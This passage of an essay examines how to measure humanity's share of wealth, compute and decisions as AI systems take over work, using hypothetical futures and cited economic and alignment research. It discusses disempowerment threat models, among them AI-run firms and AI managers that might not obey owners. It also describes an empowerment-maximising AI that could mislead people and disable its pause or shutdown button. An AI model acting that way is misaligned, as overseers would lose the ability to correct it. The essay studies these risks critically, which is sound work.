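| Wealth three times as much as compute | 67.5% |
| Both equally, as substitutes | 55% |
| Compute three times as much as wealth | 42.5% |
| Only the smaller share | 30% |

Each person gives a definite answer, so the approach can always compare the two worlds for that person. World B is a uniform 50%, so anyone whose answer is above 50% prefers world A. A single figure for humanity still requires a rule for combining the answers. The median would always provide a figure, but almost half of people might prefer the world it ranks lower. Giving priority to the people with the lowest answers would protect those who care most about compute, but it would let a few people determine the result.

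The answers would also be hard to trust. Few people know what a share of the world's compute would let them do, and many of those affected haven't been born. People's preferences could change too. If people stopped caring about compute, world A would be worth a uniform share of 80% to them, and humanity's measured share would rise even if humans gained no compute.

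## Scenarios in which humans keep their wealth and lose compute or decisions

The four hypothetical scenarios below list each measure separately because a combined score doesn't show which of its parts changed. Humans start each scenario with a 99% share on every measure. They count as having kept their share of something if they still hold at least 89% of it.

In the first scenario, humans own 90% of all assets, including 90% of the chips, but AI managers run nearly everything. Humans decide how 5% of the world's compute is used and make 5% of consequential decisions.

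In the second scenario, AI-run firms buy most of the new chips. The world has 100 units of compute, and humans own 20 and direct 15. Compute has become so cheap that all 100 units make up only 5% of the world's wealth. Humans own the other 95% and a fifth of the compute, so they hold 96% of wealth. They still run most governments and older companies, and they make 60% of decisions.

The AI-run firms in this future have no human shareholders. Current law is an obstacle to this, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that some AI systems may come to effectively own themselves. A foundation whose rules leave every decision to an AI system would be close to that. If people did own shares in these firms, the firms' compute would count as theirs, and the second future would look much more like the first.

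In the third scenario, humans own a fifth of all wealth and a fifth of all compute, and they direct the chips they own. The constitution also gives an elected human assembly a veto over new laws and large projects. This veto covers 96% of consequential decisions.

In the fourth, humans hold 90% of everything, but 500 people hold 95% of humanity's part.

| Future | Wealth | Compute, by owner | Compute, by decision-maker | Decisions |
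|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI managers run human property | 90%, kept | 90%, kept | 5%, lost | 5%, lost |
| 2. AI-run firms own the new compute | 96%, kept | 20%, lost | 15%, lost | 60%, lost |
| 3. Humans have a fifth of the wealth and a veto | 20%, lost | 20%, lost | 20%, lost | 96%, kept |
| 4. A few hundred people hold nearly everything | 90%, kept | 90%, kept | 90%, kept | 90%, kept |

Humans keep their share on at least one measure in every row. They keep it on all four in only one future, where more than eight billion people have 4.5% of the world's wealth.

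The 96% in the third row counts every decision that a human "no" would have stopped. But no decision passes without a proposal from an AI system either. If the two sides share the credit equally, as they do under both voting indices, the human figure is 48% and the conclusion reverses. A veto mostly protects what people already have. The assembly can save a forest by rejecting a plan to clear it, but it can't get a hospital built unless an AI system proposes one.

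### When a few hundred people hold humanity's share

The 500 people in the fourth future own an average of about 0.17% of the world's wealth each, roughly 310 million times as much as the average person outside the group. The human share adds up the wealth of all humans, so it would still be 90% if that wealth were divided equally among them.

The size of the smallest decisive coalition, which Moon and Boudreaux proposed tracking, does capture the difference. If control followed wealth and the 500 had equal fortunes, 293 of them could outvote everyone else, human or AI. If humanity's 90% were instead spread equally among all people, forming a majority would require nearly 4.6 billion of them.

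Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that AI could make present inequality permanent. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advisers, every fortune grows at the same rate. Someone 100 times as rich as you when this begins will still be 100 times as rich in a century.

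In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives reasons to expect something worse. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily invest in them. Trammell's example is Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The sultan of Oman could invest in it directly, but an American with a workplace pension could not. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, but ordinary savers missed the earlier growth. If the rich earn 12% a year and everyone else earns 10%, a 100-fold wealth gap grows to nearly 250-fold after 50 years.

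Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. And if AI made the world more stable, it could prevent the shocks that used to break up fortunes. Trammell concludes that, unless the rich become more generous than they have ever been, only a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

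The fourth future might not last, however. Few people could personally oversee a six-hundredth of the world's assets, so the 500 would probably hand most choices to AI managers. Humans would then lose their share of decisions too, and the result would be a more unequal version of the first future.

### Living on the returns from capital

The economist Robin Hanson described a world like the first future in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a software copy of a particular human brain. Ems do almost all the work, for wages close to the cost of running them, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. The economy doubles roughly every month. Ordinary humans retire to places away from the crowded em cities and live on their investments. People who have no assets, insurance or generous relatives when this period begins may not survive it.

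If wealth doubled every month, $3,000 of investments would earn $3,000 in the first month, which many people could live on if prices stayed the same. But someone who spent all their returns would lose half their share of the world's wealth every month, leaving them with about 1/4,000 of their original share after a year. Even someone who spent only a tenth of their returns and reinvested the rest would lose 46% of their share in a year. Retired humans could therefore live well while their share of the world's wealth soon fell to almost nothing.

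Human shareholders also couldn't supervise what they owned. An em manager would experience almost three years for each day that passed for humans, so a shareholder who asked a question in the morning might get a reply from the manager's successor.

Hanson thinks ems might well leave human property alone, because they would rely on the same courts and contracts to deal with each other. Taking everything from retired humans could make ems doubt that their own savings were safe. This is a good reason to expect some restraint, but governments have sometimes seized one group's property without causing property rights to collapse for everyone else. Henry VIII took the lands of England's monasteries in the 1530s, and English landowners went on buying, selling and inheriting estates much as before.

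Humanity's share in Hanson's *The Age of Em* also depends on whether ems count as human. Ems remember human childhoods and have human personalities. If they count, humans hold 100% of everything. If only people with biological bodies count, humans make almost none of the decisions.

### Whether institutions would serve people they didn't need

Kulveit and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that humans could stay comfortable owners. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

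In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because companies need their work. If AI did the work instead, people would no longer get that money from their jobs, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the economy grows quickly by official measures, but almost all activity goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that have nothing to do with human wants.

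This part of the argument is weaker in the first future, where people own 90% of all assets. They receive most of the income from those assets, so companies still have a strong reason to sell to them. The threat comes from the state, which decides whether to enforce their property rights.

States have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws voluntarily. A government that raises 80% of its revenue from people's work would lose most of its budget in a general strike, while one that raises 5% this way would lose little. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated police may not face that risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that depend less on their citizens to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can more easily neglect their citizens.

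Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one, so good institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and ministries, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need people to work for it.

Taxing AI companies and supporting everyone with the money is one solution to lost wages, but it can make the political problem worse, because people then depend on the government for their income while the government depends on them for very little. This could happen without anyone planning it, with each company, ministry and household adopting AI because it works better, and each AI system doing exactly what its user asked.

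To detect the change, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. All three measures could rise sharply while humanity's wealth share stayed at 90%.

### The argument from landed aristocracies

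*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that humans who own the capital at the start of an AI boom could become minor players, as European aristocrats did within 100 to 200 years of 1750. The aristocrats would have seemed well placed to profit from industrialisation, because factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment. They owned most of the land, which was the main form of capital in 1750, and they dominated politics.

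Industrialization changed the form of capital. Industrialists often began with little money, but a successful factory could grow much faster than a farm. People who own most of today's houses and companies might similarly own little of what matters later, such as AI systems.

An investor could try to avoid this by buying a small part of everything, but new firms are hard to buy into early. Fast-growing firms can often finance themselves from profits, so they may never need to offer outsiders a stake. Suppose humans own 90% of all companies, which are worth 100 in total. Some years later, those companies are worth 150, and new ones in which humans own nothing are worth 350. Humans now hold 135 of the 500, or 27%, although none of their investments failed.

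Beren also argues that some of the value of capital always goes to the people or agents who use it. Suppose three AI firms would pay up to 10, 20 and 30 for an hour on the same machine, and the human owner has to charge them all the same price. The owner earns the most by charging 20. Two firms pay, the owner earns 40, and the firm that would have paid 30 keeps a gain of 10 that it can invest for itself. To take that gain too, the owner would have to know what the hour was worth to each firm. Landlords could charge tenant farmers nearly all of the surplus because they knew roughly what a field would yield, but they had much less idea what a cotton mill would earn.

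Small losses to AI systems add up because the systems can invest what they gain. If humans keep a fraction k of the growth on their own capital, and AI systems get the rest plus all the growth on their own capital, the human share of wealth is multiplied by (1 + k)/2 each time total wealth doubles. In the table, humans start out owning everything.

| Growth on human capital that humans keep | Human share after 10 doublings | After 50 doublings |
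|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 90% | 60% | 8% |
| 50% | 6% | Under 0.001% |

Beren thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. An economy growing 3% a year takes more than two centuries to double ten times, but in Hanson's world this takes less than a year. Beren expects the process to last decades or centuries, and thinks people may become far richer throughout.

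On this argument, the second future is much less stable than the first because AI systems there already own capital. The AI-run firms start with only 4% of the world's wealth, but if their wealth grows by 30% a year and humans' by 5%, they overtake humans after 15 years. In the first future, AI managers are free to use the capital as they choose, but the returns legally belong to the human owners, so the owners lose wealth to the managers only if the managers keep some of those returns.

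### What landed families actually lost

People tend to notice the European noble families who kept their castles and forget the ones who lost everything in a revolution. This weakens the common reply that owning capital perhaps worked rather well for nobles, since their heirs are still rich on average. Historical records give a better test, at least for Britain.

Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, studied what about 3,000 hereditary peers left when they died. They found that the peers' decline began only after the First World War and had no link to farmland prices, although historians had blamed it on falling land values from the 1870s. They also found that in every decade the median peer died a millionaire in today's money. The peers' fortunes shrank, but so did those of other rich people. The richest 1% of Britons owned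 around 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious decline even later, from the Second World War. Rich businessmen received new titles between the wars, which hid the losses of older families. Peers' estates began to recover in the 1980s and eventually reached Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to everyone else's incomes. This fits Beren's point about becoming richer while owning a smaller share.

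These studies can't show when landowners first began to decline relative to manufacturers, because the records begin in 1858, about a century after industrialisation started. They also leave out much of the land and money that families held in trusts. Britain may be unusual, too. Bond and Morton contrast the rich British peers they studied with the Swedish nobles in *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019), whose wealth was more modest.

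The British aristocracy's political power disappeared much faster than its money. In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons (60%) came from the nobility or gentry. Between the two world wars, barely a tenth came from landed families, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Cannadine's history of the aristocracy's decline.

The order of events supports Beren's conclusion that wealth doesn't guarantee power, but not his explanation. Landed families lost most of their Commons seats before peers' wealth had fallen much, so shrinking fortunes can't have been the main cause. A more likely cause is that Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and then gave the vote to many more people, so tenants no longer had to support their landlord's candidate. The comparison is imperfect because most of the gentry in the Commons figures were not peers.

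### How secure a legal veto can be

British peers once had the kind of veto that protects humans in the third future. *Two Houses go to war* (Evans, 2024) explains that the House of Lords could refuse any bill until 1911. The Lords blocked much of the programme of the Liberal government elected in 1906 and rejected the budget in 1909.

The government called an election in January 1910 on a promise to limit the Lords' power, and another in December. It also threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote the Conservatives and their allies, who had 479 members in the Lords to the Liberals' 88. This would have taken nearly 400. In August 1911, the Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. From then on, they could delay most bills for two or three years but couldn't stop them.

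Parliament also removed most hereditary peers from the House of Lords in 1999 but let up to 92 stay. An act to remove the rest received royal assent on 18 March 2026, according to the House of Lords Library.

Extending the human assembly's veto to constitutional changes might not be enough to protect it in the third future. The House of Lords could legally have rejected the Parliament Act, but it voted for the Act because the government had threatened to create enough new peers to outvote its opponents. A veto is therefore secure only if nobody else can add members to the body that holds it or make the consequences of refusing worse than those of agreeing. AI systems could be a greater danger than new peers were, because they are easy to copy. If the law gave each of them a vote for the assembly, a company could create a million new voters in an afternoon.

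Evans notes, however, that the Lords still have some bargaining power over governments in a hurry, because they can threaten a delay of 13 months or more.

### What truly aligned AI would change

A stronger reply to Beren is that the aristocrats fell behind because industrialists and workers had their own interests. If 90% of those people had been devoted to making aristocrats richer, the aristocrats could have kept about 90% of the new economy. AI systems that really wanted what their owners wanted would find or start promising new firms and tell their owners everything they knew.

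Christiano argues in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machines, unlike workers, can probably be owned and controlled by the people who produce them. A simple model in which people keep what their resources produce could therefore fit an economy run on AI better than it fits ours.

Wealth might even become a better measure of influence. Today, money often fails to buy talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. If anyone could buy a copy of the best engineer, the richer company would have a much bigger advantage.

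I find this reply convincing if alignment works, but it can't show that humans will keep their wealth when alignment is in doubt.

The reply assumes what measuring humanity's share is supposed to test. *Dos Capital* questions why anyone should assume that humans will keep owning most of the capital or making meaningful decisions once AI systems and robots multiply without limit. Beren accepts that companies have little direct reason to build AI agents that work for themselves, but he expects such agents to appear anyway, through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. He wants governments to stop them from copying and supporting themselves.

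Taxes could also recover some of the value that humans lose. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing part of it for their own purposes. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

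Such a tax could stop the human share of capital from falling to zero. If 1% of human capital passed to AI systems each year, and humans invested the proceeds of a 4% tax on AI capital, the human share would settle at 80%, because 1% of 80 equals 4% of 20. Korinek and Lockwood want the revenue to benefit people, but the human share would be lower if people spent it instead of investing it. Humans who had lost control of the government might also be unable to collect the tax, so keeping their wealth could depend on keeping control of some decisions.

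### Who controls the capital when governments share it out

Governments could share the gains from AI in ways that give citizens very different amounts of control. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank five arrangements from least control to most.

| Arrangement | What citizens receive | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Nothing |
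| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | Their votes for politicians, who can also use the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Their own votes as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines or buildings | A device that can redirect, shut down or destroy them |

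All five could pay each citizen the same $50,000 a year, so comparing incomes would show no difference. But a citizen with basic capital would own the source of the money, while one with a basic income might own nothing. Shareholders, including a state that holds shares, also keep their claim on a company that moves abroad.

The ranking isn't strict. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic wealth fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than scattered shares would. A fund with 30% of a company can vote as a bloc. If ten million citizens split the same 30% equally, each has 0.000003% and little reason to vote, because a stake that small almost never changes the result.

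Kill switches are meant to replace the strike by letting owners stop production by turning off their machines, as workers can by staying at home. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destruction devices in critical infrastructure could be immensely risky. The switches might also give less leverage than they seem to. Under the earlier formula for output, turning off 30% of an abundant supply of compute lowers output by only 4%, while turning off 90% lowers it by 45%. A few angry citizens would therefore achieve little unless most of the others joined them.

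Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of cash, even though people could use a basic income to buy shares themselves. People used to living on wages might save too little. Concentrated ownership could let the richest people dominate everyone else, so spreading it out protects even those who wouldn't have paid for the protection. And a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply, or in private companies that small savers can't reach.

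How much this matters depends on whether a government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed. Trammell and Ho describe the case for pessimism much as Kulveit and colleagues do. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because employers needed educated workers in cities, and those workers could organise and strike. Without those conditions, democracy might eventually disappear.

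But they think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work the market values little, including many who are elderly, disabled or destitute. Rich taxpayers keep the system going partly by policing each other. If one cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that force the cheat to pay, and the others know the same would happen to them.

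The elderly are an imperfect precedent because workers expect to grow old and so have a selfish reason to keep pensions generous. The owners of AI companies would lack that reason because they wouldn't expect to become poor. But people living on transfers would be a large majority of voters, which should protect them as long as elections decide who governs.

Trammell and Ho also see a weakness in relying on the rich to police each other. The same reasoning could support a world without taxes, in which each robot owner gave money to the public every year because the others would stop cooperating with any owner who didn't. A sudden shock or a new bargain among the owners could end that arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

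## Which measure should decide whether alignment has succeeded

Whether a wealth fund or a veto would be enough depends on what alignment is supposed to preserve. The table applies six possible standards to the four futures. For standards that produce a percentage, the pass mark is again 89%.

| Standard | AI managers run human property | AI-run firms own the new compute | Humans have a fifth of the wealth and a veto | 500 people hold nearly everything |
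|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources that people can redirect later | Passes if the managers would obey | Passes if the firms would sell | Fails | Passes |
| Human participation in decisions | Fails | Fails | Passes if a veto counts in full | Passes |
| People getting what they want | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to take decisions back | Passes if the managers would give them up | Passes if governments could still control the firms | Passes if the assembly could make its own proposals | Passes |
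| Sum of each person's power to reach their goals | Depends on whether the managers would obey | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but worse than an equal division |
| Lowest human share on any measure | Fails (5%) | Fails (15%) | Fails (20%) | Passes (90%) |

The future with 500 owners does best because most of these standards treat humanity as a single holder.

### Resources that people can redirect later

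Christiano's argument implies that humans should keep flexible influence. He thinks our decisions affect the long run mostly by changing how much weight different preferences have, and that preferences have weight today largely because the people who hold them control resources. On this view, it matters little who makes day-to-day decisions. Christiano wrote in 2019 that there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, and he did not treat this as a failure.

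Whether the future with AI managers passes depends on how the managers would respond to an order that nobody has given. If they would obey the owners' order to stop building factories and start building hospitals, humans could redirect 90% of the world's assets, but if they would carry on with the factories, humans could redirect very little. In the future with AI-run firms, the firms' compute is worth only 4% of the world's wealth, so humans could easily afford all of it, but they could buy it only if the firms would sell.

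People can also keep control of their resources while someone else changes how they want to use those resources. If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, a rival who can change what the owner wants doesn't need to steal the system. Christiano lists this as one way that copying an AI's strategy could fail. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but they might not accept that isolation.

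Christiano imagines that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might be easier to convert people to than subtler values. Its believers could then gain influence by persuasion in a way nobody else could copy, while the human share of resources stayed the same.

### Taking part in decisions

Someone who wants to prevent what Bales calls disenfranchisement could require that humans keep taking part in consequential decisions and check this with Moon and Boudreaux's metrics. The future with AI managers would clearly fail this requirement, and the future with a veto would pass only if blocking a decision counts as much as making one.

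Counting who takes part can fail to distinguish the people who do the work from the people who direct it. Carlsmith's 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard supplies the labour, but the parents' values direct it, so the parents can sleep through the night without losing any influence over their children's safety. Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive after AGI. Keeping it important to the economy would require massive limits on competition, and Carlsmith doubts that this is the right path in the long term.

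A participation standard is therefore easier to defend if it covers only decisions about aims. But people often learn what they want by dealing with details. A mayor who has sat through years of planning disputes probably has better-founded views about housing than one who picks a goal from a list. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that taking part in public business educates citizens. If he was right, people who left every detail to AI systems might gradually form fewer considered views for those systems to follow.

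### Being powerful and being lucky

Perhaps all that matters is whether people get what they want. Economists who judge policies by how well they satisfy preferences could hold this view. It implies that alignment would have succeeded even if people had handed over every decision, as long as they liked the results.

"Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?", a 1980 article by the political philosopher Brian Barry, separates two reasons why people might get their way. A person's *success* is how often they get what they want. Their *luck* is how often they would get it without trying. Their *decisiveness* is the difference between the two.

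Suppose the residents of a town care about 100 yes-or-no questions. An AI system settles them by a fixed plan, which happens to match the residents' wishes on 95. Campaigning makes no difference, so their success and luck are both 95% and their decisiveness is zero. In a neighbouring town, residents would get their way on 50 questions if they did nothing, but campaigning raises that to 90. Their success is 90% and their decisiveness is 40%.

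The first town is better off as long as nobody changes their mind. If its residents reverse their views on 30 of the 95 questions, their success falls to 65%. The second town's success should stay near 90% if campaigning works equally well for either side. People who haven't decided what they want from the long-run future have good reason to prefer the second town.

A better AI system might detect that the residents had changed their minds and adjust its plan. By Barry's definitions the residents would still be lucky, because their own efforts would make no difference. But the results would now depend on what they wanted, which looks much more like influence. Whether it's enough depends partly on whether the system could stop adjusting. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. People who receive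 everything they want from an AI system they can't control are in a similar position.

"What people want" can also mean what they want now or what they would want after careful reflection, and Christiano usually means the second. In the comments on the post about strategy-stealing, he argued that an AI system that understood people well should be right on average about how much control to leave them, so users wouldn't generally be unhappy with it. The commenter Issa Rice found this confusing because reflection would change people's views on many things, which Rice called "the whole point of reflection". An AI system could therefore do what everyone would want after reflection while most people protested.

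The percentages for the four futures don't show whether people get what they want. The AI managers might give all eight billion people anything they asked for, or ignore them.

### Delegation that people can revoke

Another standard counts a delegated decision as human influence only while people can take it back. Shareholders have some influence over a chief executive they can dismiss, even if they never do, because the executive has a reason to keep them happy.

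In the future with AI managers, humans make 5% of decisions. Suppose another 85% concern human property, and humans could take back a fraction r of these. The human share is then

5 + 85r

which is 90% if people could take back everything and 47.5% if they could take back half. To reach 89%, they would have to be able to take back almost 99% of what they had delegated.

This calculation doesn't distinguish between taking back one decision and taking back many at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each need 20 experienced people to replace their AI managers, and only 2,000 such people remain. Any single company could find its 20, so testing one company at a time would give a score of 100%. But only 100 companies could do it at once, so the score for a general emergency is 10%. The lower score is more relevant if the same fault might affect every AI manager.

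How quickly people can take back authority matters too. A company can take a month to recover its accounts, but an army whose missile defences fail has only minutes. Taking back authority also doesn't undo what an AI system has already done with it, such as letting a species die out.

The meaning of "can" is also open to dispute. A company may have the staff to run itself without AI and still go bankrupt if it tries, because its competitors would be faster and cheaper. Every company might be in this position, even if they could all switch back safely by agreement. It seems reasonable to say that each company has lost the power to take decisions back, but that the companies as a group, or a government that regulates them all, still has it.

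The future with 500 owners passes a revocation test if the owners can dismiss their AI managers, even though nobody else can. The test therefore has to specify who must hold the power to revoke.

### A sum of everyone's power

A measure that starts from individuals can deal with this problem. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed one as a goal for AI systems, and they revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They don't try to find out what anyone wants. Instead, they list goals that a person might have and estimate the chance that the person would reach each one if they tried, with a discount for delay. If C is that chance, the 2026 version defines the person's power as

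I = log₂(ΣC^ζ)

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The unit is the bit. Someone who can choose between two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose among eight has 3 bits.

The parameter ζ (zeta) must be above 1, which favours reliable options. Suppose it is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, and a person can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, all four of them different. Each outcome has a 50% chance if the person chooses the toss that can produce it. Squaring these chances and adding them gives 4 × ¼ = 1, which means no power under this measure.

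The next formula combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂(Σ2^(−ξI))

Here the sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) controls how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. For example, if ξ is 1 and ten people have 2 bits each, P is −1.3. If one of them has 11 bits and the others have 1 each, the total is still 20 bits, but P falls to −2.2.

Heitzig and Potham wanted ξ to be high enough to protect a person's last choice. When ξ is 1, no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for cutting someone from 1 bit to zero, but gains to two other people can. For example, if three people have two options each, and one loses all choice while the others go from two options to eight, P rises. The 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each, which is three people when ξ is 2 and 1,023 when it is 10. Protecting one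 person against gains to everyone else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33.

A last step combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σγᵗ2^(−ηP))^ρ]

E is an average over possible futures, and the sum runs over times t. A smaller γ (gamma) puts more weight on the near term, a larger η (eta) favours keeping power steady over time, and a larger ρ (rho) favours reducing uncertainty. The 2025 version scored a single moment as −(ΣX^(−ξ))^η, where X is 2 to the power of a person's bits. It then averaged the discounted total over possible futures. If ρ is 1 and both versions start from the same figures for individual power, they rank futures in the same order.

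The measure has some attractive consequences. An AI system that tried to increase it would avoid giving people so many options that they made bad choices. With ζ at 2 and one plausible level of human error, the best menu has about 19 options. The system would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible and usually divide resources equally.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot didn't know what the goal was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulation had only one person, so it didn't test how the formula would work with inequality between people.

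Heitzig and Potham also describe several drawbacks. The AI system might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them reach more goals. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently end its help. If it estimated that its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. An AI system could therefore score well on this measure while failing the revocation standard. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states the company's core belief as maximising human empowerment and ensuring that people remain in control, but a system built to maximise empowerment might stop people from remaining in control.

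The formula also depends on the list of goals. Someone who can choose among 1,000 paint colours has about 10 bits of power, compared with 1 bit for someone who can only choose between two governments. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen set of goals could lead to wishful thinking. They also expect difficulties with population ethics. If ξ is 1 and everyone has equal power, doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit, although nobody has lost anything.

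Finally, the measure leaves out the AI systems' own power, so it isn't a share. An AI system doing research might make discoveries that only it could understand and use, so its power could grow much faster than people's. Heitzig and Potham think it's debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too.

In the future with 500 owners, everyone else holds 4.5% of the wealth. If the world became 100 times richer, that share would be worth four and a half times all the wealth that exists today. Most people might then have more power to reach their goals than they have now, and the measure could show an improvement, though a smaller one than if the 500 had shared their wealth.

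### The lowest human share

A cautious regulator who didn't know which resource would matter most could use the lowest human share across all the measures, which would also avoid having to weight them. The copying argument gives this rule some support, because the resource in which humans are weakest limits how many groups they can form to match the AI's.

But someone still has to decide which measures to include, and adding one can lower the result but never raise it. If the list included skill at chess, the human share would already be close to zero. A defender of the rule would probably want to add a measure of how widely people share their power, which would make the future with 500 owners fail.

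A longer list of measures also produces more false alarms. If each measure has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a serious loss in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% with four measures and 64% with twenty. A low human share can be harmless too, as when programmers stopped writing machine instructions by hand. The rule is better for deciding what to investigate than for declaring that alignment has failed.

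### Whether humans should keep their share at all

Some AI systems might be conscious and have interests of their own. If there were as many of these systems as people, and each had the same claim to influence as a person, humans would be entitled to only 50% of the influence, and a standard that required them to keep 89% would be unjust.

One reply is that a being can deserve protection without deserving power. Children have strong claims to food and safety, but they can't vote. But James Mill misused this reasoning in 1820 when he argued that women didn't need the vote because their fathers and husbands would look after their interests.

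A better reply is that AI systems can be copied, so if each copy had an equal claim to influence, whoever owned the most chips could decide how much humans deserved. People could also share influence with AI systems later, once they understood them better, but might be unable to get it back if they gave it up too early. This is a good argument for waiting, though people in power have often found reasons to wait indefinitely.

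People who accept that future generations will take over but refuse to hand anything to AI may also seem inconsistent. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific hopes for the future would be disappointed by how people live now. Christiano isn't very worried about this kind of change, partly because each of us might have been born into the next generation, and partly because our own values come from earlier generations that gave way to later ones. Christiano finds it much less clear when people should extend the same sympathy to AI.

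Another objection is that we should care about welfare rather than humanity's share of influence. In 1942, humans held essentially all the influence and used much of it to kill each other. Carlsmith judges futures by how much good they contain, including pleasure, beauty, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering. By this standard, a future in which kind AI systems held 90% of the influence could be better than one in which cruel people held 90%.

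Carlsmith nevertheless assumes, while admitting it isn't obvious, that a good future needs agents with good values to hold a decent amount of power. On that assumption, the share that matters is the one held by those agents, human or not. It could fall even if alignment worked perfectly. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that only want to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what they wanted. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, so by that estimate doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

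People who care only about welfare also have to say who will judge it. If AI systems judge it and are mistaken about what is good for people, humans need enough influence to correct them. Human influence is therefore valuable as insurance, even to those who don't value it for its own sake. But for this purpose, humans don't need 99% of the influence, or even a majority, as long as they can still correct serious mistakes.

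### Measures for different purposes

A measure can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Air pressure helps predict storms, for example, but people don't value high pressure for its own sake. The best measure for forecasting how much work AI systems will be able to take over is whichever has predicted such changes most accurately, and total compute may do well.

An *early warning* has to come while people can still act on it. If missing a real loss would be 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it's worth responding whenever the chance of a real loss exceeds about 1%. This favours sensitive measures, such as the lowest human share or a drill that shows people can no longer do a job without AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes three figures side by side: how much of the company's AI research AI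 performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Together they can show a problem that one figure alone would not, such as AI doing more of the research while oversight gets worse.

A *final judgment* can be slower, but it has to measure what people care about. The revocation standard has an advantage here because it lets people reach a different judgment later. It still needs support from other standards, because people could keep the power to take every decision back and still live badly, or 500 people could hold that power for everyone.

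Knowing the purpose of a measure therefore narrows the choice without settling it. Even if the purpose is early warning, people still have to decide which outcome they want to be warned about. Someone who thinks only welfare matters has no reason to worry about a fall in humanity's share of decisions unless it predicts lower welfare, while someone who values self-government would treat the fall as a loss in itself.

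### What happens when one number governs

People have a reason to manipulate any measure that governs behaviour. A debate among AI companies in late 2026 over limits on what AI can do showed how this could happen. The debate was not about humanity's share of influence, but the problems are similar.

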